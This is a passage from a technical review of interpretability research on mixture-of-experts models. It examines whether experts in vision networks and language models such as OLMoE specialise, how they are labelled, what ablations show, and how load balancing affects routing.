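| 3 | poppy, orange, rose, tulip, sunflower |
| 4 | chair, cockroach, telephone, lamp, bottle |

Pavlitska and colleagues describe such groups as flowers, marine animals and furniture. These names fit most of the classes, but not the mountain among the marine animals, the orange among the flowers or the cockroach among the household objects. Colour might explain the first two, and a plain background the cockroach. Without further tests, it is hard to tell whether an expert has learned a concept of a flower or responds to bright colours in the middle of a picture.

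Experts may match single classes more closely when a network has fewer classes and uses routing only in its final stage. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier eight experts, with two active per picture. Its accuracy was 88.16 per cent, compared with 87.86 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size. Most experts were strongly associated with one or two of the ten classes, but one or two experts handled many classes. A shared ResNet-18 processed the pictures before they reached the router, so it had already done much of the work of telling the classes apart.

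### Do similar classes share a module?

A network could assign each class to a single module and still group the classes at random, as the eight-class example showed. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore matched each ImageNet class to its dominant module, which handled most of its photographs, and compared the resulting groups with broad ImageNet categories. Classes from the same category shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Training never used these categories, so SCM meets the requirement of coherent inputs, at least for broad groups.

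The strength of this result depends on the number of modules, which the paper doesn't state alongside the ratio. With four equal modules, two classes would share a module by chance 24 per cent of the time, so three times chance would be about 73 per cent. With 16 equal modules, three times chance would be about 16 per cent.

To test stability, the researchers compared networks trained separately with four, eight and 16 modules. They took every pair of classes that shared a module in the smaller division and counted how many still shared one in the larger. The chance figures come from shuffling the classes among the larger network's modules:

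| Change in the number of modules | SCM: pairs kept together | SCM: chance | Clustered: pairs kept together | Clustered: chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 8 | 28% | 14% | 22% | 24% |
| 8 to 16 | 27% | 6% | 11% | 10% |

In a perfect hierarchy, each of four modules of 25 classes would split neatly into halves, and 48 per cent of the pairs would stay together. SCM's 28 per cent is a little under halfway from chance to that figure. The groups partly recur, so someone who had interpreted one network would have a head start on another but would still have to check every module.

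On a second measure, an average of 69 per cent of the classes in each module of the eight-module network came from a single module of the four-module network. This is less impressive than it looks, because the clustered network scored 66 per cent even though it kept no more pairs together than chance. A high score may only mean that one large module contains most of the classes. The two networks also differ in both the training run and the number of modules. Comparing runs with the same number of modules would isolate the effect of the random start, but the paper only illustrates that comparison with diagrams of two runs.

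### Does the network need the module?

Rossigneux and Haroun switched off one module at a time in networks with four modules in both fc2 and fc3. They counted a class as a module's own if that module was its dominant one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost:

| Layer and network | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
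| fc2, unmodified | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| fc2, clustered | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| fc2, SCM | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| fc3, unmodified | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| fc3, clustered | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| fc3, SCM | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In fc2, SCM's gap is almost the same as the unmodified network's, even though its mutual information is many times higher. SCM does better when the losses are compared as a ratio, with a module's own classes losing about twice as much as the others, versus 1.5 times as much in the unmodified network. SCM has a clear advantage in fc3, where the smallest gap for any of its modules is 11.89 points and the largest in the unmodified network is 8.91.

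An ordinary network shows a gap because the test assigns each class to the block of neurons that responds to it most strongly, and removing that block is likely to do the most damage. Golechha and colleagues likewise found class-specific groups in CIFAR-10 networks whether or not they had trained the groups to be separate. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence that a training method created specialized blocks.

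The clustered network's large gap in fc2 also needs caution because its modules owned very uneven numbers of classes. One owned 69 of the 100 and another only three. In fc3, one module owned 86. The gap for a module that owns three classes may be weak evidence of how the network divides the rest. SCM's modules each owned between 23 and 28 classes in both layers, so its gaps measure a division that covers the whole task.

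A further control would remove random, equally sized sets of neurons from the SCM network itself, as Hod and colleagues did with ordinary networks. The SCM ablations also come from a single training run and, like any ablation in a one-hot layer, partly reflect which module each photograph is routed to. SCM meets the requirement of causal need in fc3 only in this limited sense.

Rossigneux and Haroun do not report swapping one module for another, which would test more directly whether a module is necessary and sufficient for the inputs routed to it. Pavlitska and colleagues ran a similar test by giving a single expert all the weight and measuring its accuracy on every class. In the network with the strongest balancing penalty, the correlation between an expert's accuracy on a class and its usual routing weight for that class was 0.87. Their experts therefore differed in both the inputs they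 received and the classes they could classify accurately. The same test would be easy to run on SCM.

### Finding out what a module responds to

Rossigneux and Haroun also did not test whether a written description could predict how a module behaves on new images. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) came closer to such a test, with networks of four, eight or 16 experts. A learned router with a balancing penalty chose two experts for each image. The networks trained without class labels, by learning to match altered versions of the same photograph.

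The researchers then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert and recorded the length of each expert's output. On test photographs from the same ten-class collection, one expert seemed to specialise in deer. They repeated the test with THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. There, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy images with fine detail, a texture that the deer photographs also had.

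To describe the experts more systematically, Tangtartharakul and Storrs used 66 properties, such as "animal-related" and "metallic", derived from millions of human judgements of which objects are alike. In the four-expert network, a linear combination of these properties explained between 42 and 54 per cent of the variation in the router's scores, which measure how much it favours each expert for an image, but only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in the strength of the experts' outputs.

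In SCM, the strength of the modules' responses determines the router's choice, so the router's preferences and the response strengths can't diverge in this way. But it is still unclear whether a "dog module" detects dogs or grass. Running every SCM module on a broader collection such as THINGS would help to answer this.

The experts in *Beyond Routing* were also more alike than the images they responded to most suggested. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on each expert's output, all four experts separated the categories in very similar ways. To see which differences persisted across training runs, the researchers trained ten networks of each size and compared how the experts arranged the 1,854 THINGS objects by similarity. In all three sizes, the experts fell mainly into two groups, one responding most to animate and organic things and the other to artificial, geometric ones.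 The most reproducible description of an expert was therefore very broad, even in networks with 16 experts.

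## Do the experts inside language models have describable functions?

Short written labels fit many experts in language models and can often predict when an expert will run. But the labels are based on each expert's strongest responses, so they may miss most of what it usually does. In experiments, models also often still work after experts are removed.

Language models differ from the one-hot recipe in several ways, including how many experts they use. The sketch network in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* follows the recipe closely. Its training penalises per-input entropy and uneven use of the experts, and afterwards a single expert redraws each picture. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and runs eight per layer for every token, so each token passes through 128 of the 1,024 experts.

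The model also combines the experts' outputs by adding each layer's result to a running hidden state called the residual stream, which all later layers read. At the end, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much one expert contributed to the score of a word such as "room". However, later layers may strengthen that contribution, cancel it or make it redundant.

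Researchers first disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects or in particular tokens. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers reported subject specialists, while the Mixtral and OpenMoE papers reported that routing mainly followed surface features such as the token itself. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that Mixtral got this result because its experts were built from an existing ordinary model, and OpenMoE because it was trained too little. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both sides counted how often the router selected each expert on texts sorted by subject. This method counts every word of a maths problem as maths, including the story around it, and ignores how much each selected expert contributes.

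### Do experts have cleaner neurons?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee give a third answer, that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They first compared neurons in six mixture-of-experts models with neurons in six ordinary (dense) models. Their method, sparse probing, tests whether a few neurons are enough to detect a concept. They used 58 concepts, including verbs, subscripts in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), loops in code and words with a capital letter.

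For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. In every expert, or every layer of a dense model, they found the k neurons (with k ranging from 1 to 64) whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples. They trained a simple classifier on those neurons using three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true examples found). For each concept and each k, they reported the best expert or layer in the whole model.

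A single neuron was often enough in the best experts, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that has about as many parameters but uses seven times as many per token. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts scored higher. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

However, reporting the best result favours models with more parts to choose from:

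| Model | Experts active per layer | Experts or layers to choose from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 |

Each expert's score is also noisier, because the researchers tested it only on tokens that the router sent to it. An average OLMoE expert would receive 625 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving about 156 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every expert and every layer could really classify 80 per cent of tokens correctly, luck alone would raise the score of the best of 1,024 experts to about 90 per cent and that of the best of 32 layers to about 82. The apparent benefit of sparser routing has the same problem, because the models with a smaller active share also have more candidates.

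The filtering can also inflate F1 by raising the share of tokens that are examples of the concept. On a balanced set of tokens, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67. If 90 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, the same classifier gets 0.95 without using any neuron. The paper describes the router as a coarse first filter but mentions no rebalancing afterwards. Some of the near-perfect scores may therefore reflect how the router sorted the tokens rather than how cleanly the neurons respond to the concept. A fairer comparison would choose the best expert on one set of tokens, score it on another, and subtract the score of always answering "yes".

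Even a fair comparison of the best neurons would show only that a mixture-of-experts model is more likely to contain at least one clean neuron for a given concept, not that its typical neurons are cleaner. This is useful to someone looking for that concept, but it doesn't explain the rest of the expert.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ran two million tokens of varied text through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. They measured an expert's activity on each token as its router weight multiplied by the length of its output vector, g_i(x)‖E_i(x)‖, and ranked the snippets by the expert's highest activity on any one token.

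Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, received 20 of the top 40 snippets for each expert, along with the tokens that the expert promoted most, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. Gemini then tested the label by judging which snippets matched it in a set containing ten other top snippets for the expert and ten for different experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. A label that matched eight of the ten correct snippets and two of the wrong ones would score 0.8.

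These scores show that people can describe an expert's strongest responses. The test snippets came from the same top 40, which contain at most 1,280 tokens. If OLMoE used its experts evenly, each would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens, so a label could score perfectly and still be wrong for more than 99 per cent of them.

Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE illustrates the problem. Its label is "predicting mechanics, stats, and character classes in tabletop and video game RPGs", with an F1 of 0.82. After suitable text, it promotes words such as "dungeon" and "spell". But if the model used its experts evenly, each would handle one token in eight, and role-playing games make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text. Unless the model uses this expert very rarely, most of the tokens it handles must come from other kinds of text. The researchers also report that the router sends it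 mainly common words such as "and", "of" and "into".

*RouterInterp* suggests that an expert can cover several unrelated topics. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, likewise argue that single experts are polysemantic and that only the sequence of experts a token passes through has a coherent meaning. If an expert does cover several topics, the tokens it responds to most strongly might all come from one of them. Testing an expert's labels on randomly chosen tokens, including those it responds to weakly, would show how much of the expert's function the labels describe.

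The failed labels show that a coherent expert can also score low because the labelling model described it badly. For one expert, 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", so Gemini described it as completing common abbreviations. The expert also completed ordinary words, file paths and web addresses, and the label scored 0.46. In another case, Gemini based a label about achievement on a few verbs such as "defeat" and "prevail", although most of the examples were ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". That label scored 0.18.

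A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. Expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE scored 0.88 with a label about names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones. On closer study, Herbst and colleagues found that it responded to recurring letter patterns, such as "iy" and "aw", rather than to meaning. It was also active on GuruFocus, the name of an American investment website. Herbst and colleagues advise readers to treat labels as tentative summaries and do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

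### Predicting when an expert will run

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels could predict an expert's behaviour on new text. They chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had Gemini write 20 test cases for each expert, using only its label. Each case had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. For the role-playing expert, one prompt was "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with the target "damage".

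The researchers estimated each expert's direct contribution to the target's score by multiplying its output by the target's column of the unembedding matrix, after adjusting for the model's final normalisation. They then ranked the layer's 64 experts by this contribution. The labelled expert was usually in the top eight and sometimes first. About 80 per cent of the time, the router did not select the labelled expert on control prompts written for other experts in the layer.

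Being idle on 80 per cent of control prompts is about what chance would produce. OLMoE leaves 56 of its 64 experts idle for each token, so an evenly used expert would be idle 87.5 per cent of the time on any prompt. Ranking in the top eight also means little more than being selected, because the other 56 experts contribute nothing.

The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the labelled experts on their own prompts, whereas random selection would pick each one 12.5 per cent of the time. The labels therefore predict when these experts run, which partly meets the earlier requirement that an expert's contents be describable. How often an expert ranked first is a better measure of whether its label also describes its output.

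### Narrow tasks or narrow subjects?

Herbst and colleagues sort the labelled experts into four loose types. Some complete word fragments, such as chemical suffixes, and others continue grammatical structures, such as phrases joined by "and". A third type supplies subject knowledge, for example about patents, and a fourth keeps the formatting valid. Their clearest example of the fourth type is expert 17 in the final layer of OLMoE. This expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored a perfect 1.0.

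To test this picture without labels, they sorted the vocabulary into groups of similar tokens, using between 10 broad groups and 5,000 narrow ones. They then measured how far each expert's distribution over these groups differed from the average for its layer, both for the tokens the expert received and for the tokens it promoted. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

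An expert's score can depend on how many groups the vocabulary is divided into. Suppose a vocabulary has two broad groups of two words each, and the layer promotes all four words equally. A subject expert that promotes both words of one group scores 0.31 whether we compare groups or single words. A task expert that promotes one word from each group scores 0 when we compare groups and 0.31 when we compare words. In the late layers of OLMoE, scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 groups than with ten, which the researchers take as evidence for task experts.

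Their case studies show why this inference is weak:

| Expert | Received tokens, 10 groups | Received tokens, 5,000 groups | Promoted tokens, 10 groups | Promoted tokens, 5,000 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Letter patterns in names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The role-playing expert covers a narrow subject, yet its score rises just as steeply as the bracket-closing expert's. Splitting groups into smaller ones can't lower this kind of score, and raises it whenever an expert is used more for some words in a group than for others. The rise shows that experts are narrower than "biology" or "code", but not whether they specialize in a narrow task or a narrow subject.

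Zhuo and colleagues labelled experts in a different way, and most of the labels were narrow subjects. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the combined output of an expert layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The autoencoder computes each feature from a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, which are themselves weighted sums over experts, so each active feature splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus a constant. If two experts contribute 3 and 1 to a "Java import statement" feature, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent.

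The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and said that an expert dominated a feature if its share was at least 20 per cent. In layer 30, one of the three layers they studied, 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert. GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 features for each of the layer's 128 experts and then summarised them in a label. For four experts, the researchers also checked how many of the descriptions fitted the expert's theme:

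| Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share of other experts' features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

This method samples evenly from all the features an expert dominates, so it covers more than the strongest examples. But it gives a feature that is active once in a million tokens the same weight as one that is active in every sentence, so Java may account for less than 87 per cent of the Java expert's activity.

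Broader sampling also revealed experts that mix topics. Expert 72 covers both coding algorithms and exercise for muscles and joints, while expert 54 combines art with animals. When GPT-5.5 grouped all the labels, 28 experts fell under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 dealt with language, names or the form of text, such as punctuation. One layer therefore seems to contain both subject specialists and token specialists, and many are narrower than either side of the original dispute assumed.

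### What happens when experts are missing

Neither labelling study removed the experts it labelled, so neither shows that the model needs them. Herbst and colleagues call their trigger test "causal attribution", but it measures only what an expert adds directly to a word's score. Suppose an expert adds 2 to the score of "damage", but a later layer would add the same amount if the expert were removed. The test would still attribute 2 to the expert, even though removing it would leave the score unchanged. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations and with unfamiliar kinds of text.

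Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ablated experts in OLMoE. They took text from Wikipedia, chose one token and one layer at a time, and replaced the outputs of the most heavily weighted active experts with zero. In the six layers they tested, the average loss on the next token rose as follows (in nats):

| Experts removed | First layer | Tenth layer | Last layer |
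| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight experts raised perplexity by at most 9 per cent in the early and middle layers, but by 54 per cent in the last. Even there, the median increase in loss per token was under 0.02 nats, because the removal mainly affected a minority of tokens. For the worst-affected 5 per cent, the probability of the correct token fell to a fourteenth of its former value or less. An expert may therefore matter a great deal for a few tokens and hardly at all for the rest, as we would expect if its function were narrow. But the researchers chose experts by router weight, not by label, and they tested on Wikipedia text, which would rarely require a function such as closing LaTeX brackets.

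Their results also raise doubts about how Herbst and colleagues chose their examples. The activity measure behind the labels is how far the residual stream moves when the expert's output is removed. In OLMoE's last layer, but not in earlier ones, experts that moved the stream further had clearly larger effects on the final scores. So in earlier layers, the snippets with the highest activity may not be the ones where the expert matters most.

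Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested groups of experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Before ablating anything, they chose six groups of 16 experts that the router favoured for a particular language or skill. They then blocked each group, letting the router choose replacements, and measured the rise in loss on several kinds of text. A group counted as a module if it did more damage to its own texts than random groups of 16 did, and at least three times as much as to any other kind:

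| Group | Rise on its own texts (nats) | Upper limit for random groups | Largest rise on other texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed, Spanish only barely, but only Arabic still passed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Measured by accuracy, the mathematics group no longer looked selective, because blocking it lowered scores by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on a general test, although the mathematics test had only 25 problems. These results count against broad subject modules in Command A+. They don't rule out experts that specialize in narrow tasks, because a group chosen for "code" could contain specialists in many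 different operations that the model also uses on other texts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that models rely heavily on a few generalist experts. In three models, including OLMoE, they found "standing committees" of two to five experts per layer that received up to 70.5 per cent of the router's weight across nine subject areas. However, they usually recorded routing only at the last token of a multiple-choice question. Such questions tend to end in similar ways whatever the subject, which may partly explain why the same experts were chosen. In the layers they highlight, masking one layer's committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. They did not mask random experts for comparison, so the drop doesn't show that the committee matters more than other experts.

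In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that most experts in three models had little preference for any of the three kinds of task tested. Reducing the router scores of the few that did have a preference lowered Mixtral's accuracy at recognising emotions from 51 to 43 per cent.

Looking for experts with narrower functions can give clearer results. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for experts tied to single facts, using questions that a model answered correctly in some languages but not in others. Switching off the experts identified for each question left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Switching off experts identified for a different question did only slightly more damage than switching off random ones, so the effect was fairly specific to the fact.

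Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, come closest to testing labels by ablation, though in a small model with very simple experts. They labelled experts by the words they promoted, then blocked one expert from each of four categories. Blocking an expert for time words cut the probability of those words by 34 per cent, and blocking one for place words cut theirs by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts.

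Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but with 1,024 experts per layer, the random expert was probably not running. A stricter comparison would block another expert that was running on the same prompt. In OLMoE, one could switch off the expert that closes brackets in LaTeX documents and, separately, one of the seven experts running alongside it, then compare how often the model still closed its brackets.

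## Can a language model router's choices be explained?

A router's choice is easy to calculate but much harder to explain in words, apparently because most experts handle several unrelated kinds of text. Even the best explanations in words are only moderately good at predicting when an expert will run. Some of this mixing of text types may come from how engineers balance the load across experts during training, in which case they could reduce the mixing.

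### One subject or several?

In *RouterInterp*, Ilya Lasy, Nora Yinuo Cai and Kola Ayonrinde point out that text contains a vast number of narrow categories, which they call micro-domains, but a layer typically has only 8 to 128 experts. By the pigeonhole principle, some experts must handle more than one micro-domain. Similarly, if a one-hot router has four modules for 100 classes of photograph, some modules must handle more than one class.

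The open question is which micro-domains share an expert. According to the domain specialisation hypothesis, related micro-domains share an expert, so anatomy, diseases and medical procedures might all go to one medical expert. Lasy and colleagues favour the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that an expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains.

An expert might handle a collection of unrelated topics because this reduces interference. Features can share neurons with little interference if they rarely occur together, as the earlier example of three features in two neurons showed. Bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same sentence, so one expert can reuse its neurons for both, whereas anatomy and diseases often appear together and would interfere. But grouping related topics also has a benefit, because they may need the same calculations, which a shared expert would have to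 store only once.

To test the two hypotheses, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features, and then took these steps for each expert:

1. They estimated how much each feature helps the expert to be selected. An expert's margin is its score minus the score it has to beat. If an expert scores 3.4 and needs more than 3.0, a feature that adds 0.5 to its margin makes the difference.
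2. They kept the 20 features that helped most on tokens sent to the expert, compared with other tokens.
3. They generated a written description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning.
4. They counted how many clusters the expert's 20 features fell into.

Lasy and colleagues found an average of 11.3 clusters per expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert with a single coherent domain would have 1, and an expert whose features were assigned to clusters at random would have about 16.6.

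A prediction of 1 is strict, however. Both models run an eighth of their experts on each token (four of 32 in gpt-oss-20b), so an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common in text, even an expert that took only whole clusters would need about six of them. The observed counts are roughly halfway between six and the count for a random arrangement. The random figure also assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it. The experts clearly don't specialize in one narrow subject, but it is less certain how far they are from dividing the text sensibly.

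The researchers also fed gpt-oss-20b about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub and scientific papers. A few experts strongly favoured one source, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the tokens. This is evidence against experts specialising in broad areas such as "code", though an expert could still specialise in something that occurs in every source, such as lists.

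### Predicting selections from a description

An expert may have several topics, and the RouterInterp method is designed to list them. For each of the 45 features that matter most to an expert, it gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, passages in which the router selected the expert and passages in which the feature was active but the router didn't select the expert. Claude then writes a single description of the expert. For one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers bruises and other injuries, technical writing and code, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

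Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses the description to classify 100 new passages. The expert ran on at least one token in 15 of them and never ran in the other 85. The average F1 scores were:

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the highest router weights | 0.42 | – |
| Passages with the largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
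| Tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| None (always answer "yes") | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For gpt-oss-20b, the RouterInterp descriptions flagged about 64 per cent of the passages in which the expert ran, and about 47 per cent of the passages they flagged were correct. That amounts to flagging about ten of the 15 passages in which the expert ran, plus 11 in which it did not. Descriptions based on router weights flagged more of the passages in which the expert ran (81 per cent), but they were so broad that only 30 per cent of the passages they flagged were correct.

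The test may also be easier than predicting which tokens in an ordinary passage go to the expert, because the expert never runs in the 85 negative passages. If each token had an independent one-in-eight chance of going to the expert, only 1.4 per cent of 32-token passages would have no tokens sent to it, so the negative passages are probably unusual.

Going from 25 features to 45 raised the score by only 0.03 and made each description about 90 tokens longer. But the router seems to combine many features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier predicted selections for individual tokens with an F1 of 0.73 when given all the active features, but only 0.19 when given one feature per token. The features also limit the method. In layer 16, where the autoencoder was least accurate at rebuilding the hidden states, the classifier given all the active features scored 0.44.

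### Similar hidden states get similar scores

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, by Xi Wang, Soufiane Hayou and Eric Nalisnick, explains routing through the geometry of hidden states, without naming topics at all. The router computes its scores as z = Ph, where h is the hidden state and each row of the matrix P belongs to one expert. For two hidden states h_1 and h_2, the paper's first proposition is

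‖Ph_1 − Ph_2‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h_1 − h_2)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h_1 − h_2)‖

The bars denote length. Π keeps only the directions in which the model's hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference between hidden states along those main directions. The last term is small if the hidden states vary little in the other directions. In that case, if ‖PΠ‖ is 2, two hidden states 0.1 apart get scores that differ by at most about 0.2.

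Two hidden states can get the same router scores even when they are far apart. Suppose one expert's row is (1, 0, 0) and another's is (0, 1, 0). The hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) both get scores of 2 and 1, because both rows have a zero in the third position. In a router with 64 experts and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, at least 960 directions don't affect the scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed on pairs of tokens in five models that similar hidden states get similar scores, but that similar scores don't imply similar hidden states.

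The proposition limits the scores but not the final choice. If two experts score 1.00 and 0.95, a very small change in the hidden state can reverse their ranking. The proposition also holds for any matrix, including a random one, so it can't show whether routing is meaningful. Explaining the routing still requires explaining why the model gives some tokens similar hidden states. The paper concludes that specialisation comes from the hidden states and not from the routing architecture, but training shapes the two together, so the proposition alone can't separate their contributions.

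*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* suggests that similarity to past inputs accounts for much of what a router learns. The paper replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states each expert had received. Each token then went to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to its hidden state, with an adjustment to balance the load. Perplexity rose only modestly. "This token resembles the ones this expert usually gets" is therefore a fairly accurate explanation of a choice, but it helps a person only if they can tell what those tokens have in common.

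A router's choice of experts depends partly on what a word means. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about money. In every model it examined, the two uses shared fewer experts when their meanings differed than when they matched. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

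But knowing the subject of a text isn't enough to predict its experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition maths questions from 60 reasoning models and recorded which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. They then measured the overlap between two groups as the number of shared experts divided by the number in either group:

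| Solutions compared | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Same question, different writers | about 60% |
| Different questions, same writer | about 60% |
| Same question, same writer | much higher |

The writer therefore mattered about as much as the question. This isn't surprising for a router that processes one token at a time, because two solutions to the same problem can use different words and notation. The 60 per cent overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance. Two random groups that each contain half of the experts would overlap by about 33 per cent, and two that each contain three quarters would overlap by 60 per cent. Because every text was a maths solution, the result doesn't rule out that the router chooses some experts more often for maths than for other subjects.

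Routing can also change between the prompt and the answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them, but the routes diverged as the model answered the exam question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 per cent on prompts and by much more on answers. The researchers suspect that, while the model reads a prompt, the late layers are already preparing the opening words of the answer, which are nearly the same for every prompt. A label based only on prompts could miss much of what an expert does.

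### How load balancing scatters a subject

Lasy and colleagues' other reason to expect unrelated topics in one expert is load balancing. A load-balancing penalty computed on a small batch of code pushes the router to spread the code over all the experts, as with the earlier batch that contained only dogs.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested this by changing which tokens count towards the penalty. Large models train on many small batches in parallel, and most open-source software computes the penalty for each of them separately. The researchers trained a model with 3.4 billion parameters in three ways:

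| Tokens used to measure the balance | Perplexity | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each batch of 4 sequences separately | 8.167 | 41.63 |
| All 512 sequences together | 8.038 | 43.48 |
| A random sample of tokens from all 512, as large as one small batch | 8.041 | 43.37 |

The random sample worked almost as well as the full set, so the benefit came from the variety of the tokens, not their number. Balancing over all the sequences also made experts more specialised. With separate small batches, the router selected the experts about equally often for English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 for code or maths. With joint balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 for maths. So at least for broad subjects, some of the mixing is a side effect of how engineers compute the penalty, and removing it improved the model.

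The second proposition in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* offers an explanation. Write each hidden state in a batch as h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is what all the hidden states share and the differences ξ_i average to zero. When the scores are small, the softmax weight of expert k among E experts is approximately

1/E + (z_k − z̄)/E

where z̄ is the average of the token's E scores. Averaging over the batch removes the differences ξ_i and leaves only the scores that come from μ. The load is therefore balanced only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. With two experts, if μ adds 0.4 to one score and nothing to the other, the average weights are about 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty pushes them back towards equality. Since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the choice, μ then has no influence on routing.

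In a batch that contains only code, μ includes whatever code tokens have in common, so the penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a mixed batch, the same information distinguishes code tokens from the rest and can still affect the router's choice. The proof is for a router trained only for balance, so the effect should be weaker in a real model.

The routers in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing penalty, responded less to the shared direction, as the proposition predicts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick didn't see this in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which balance the load without a penalty. But those two models were also trained with a different algorithm, which might explain the difference.

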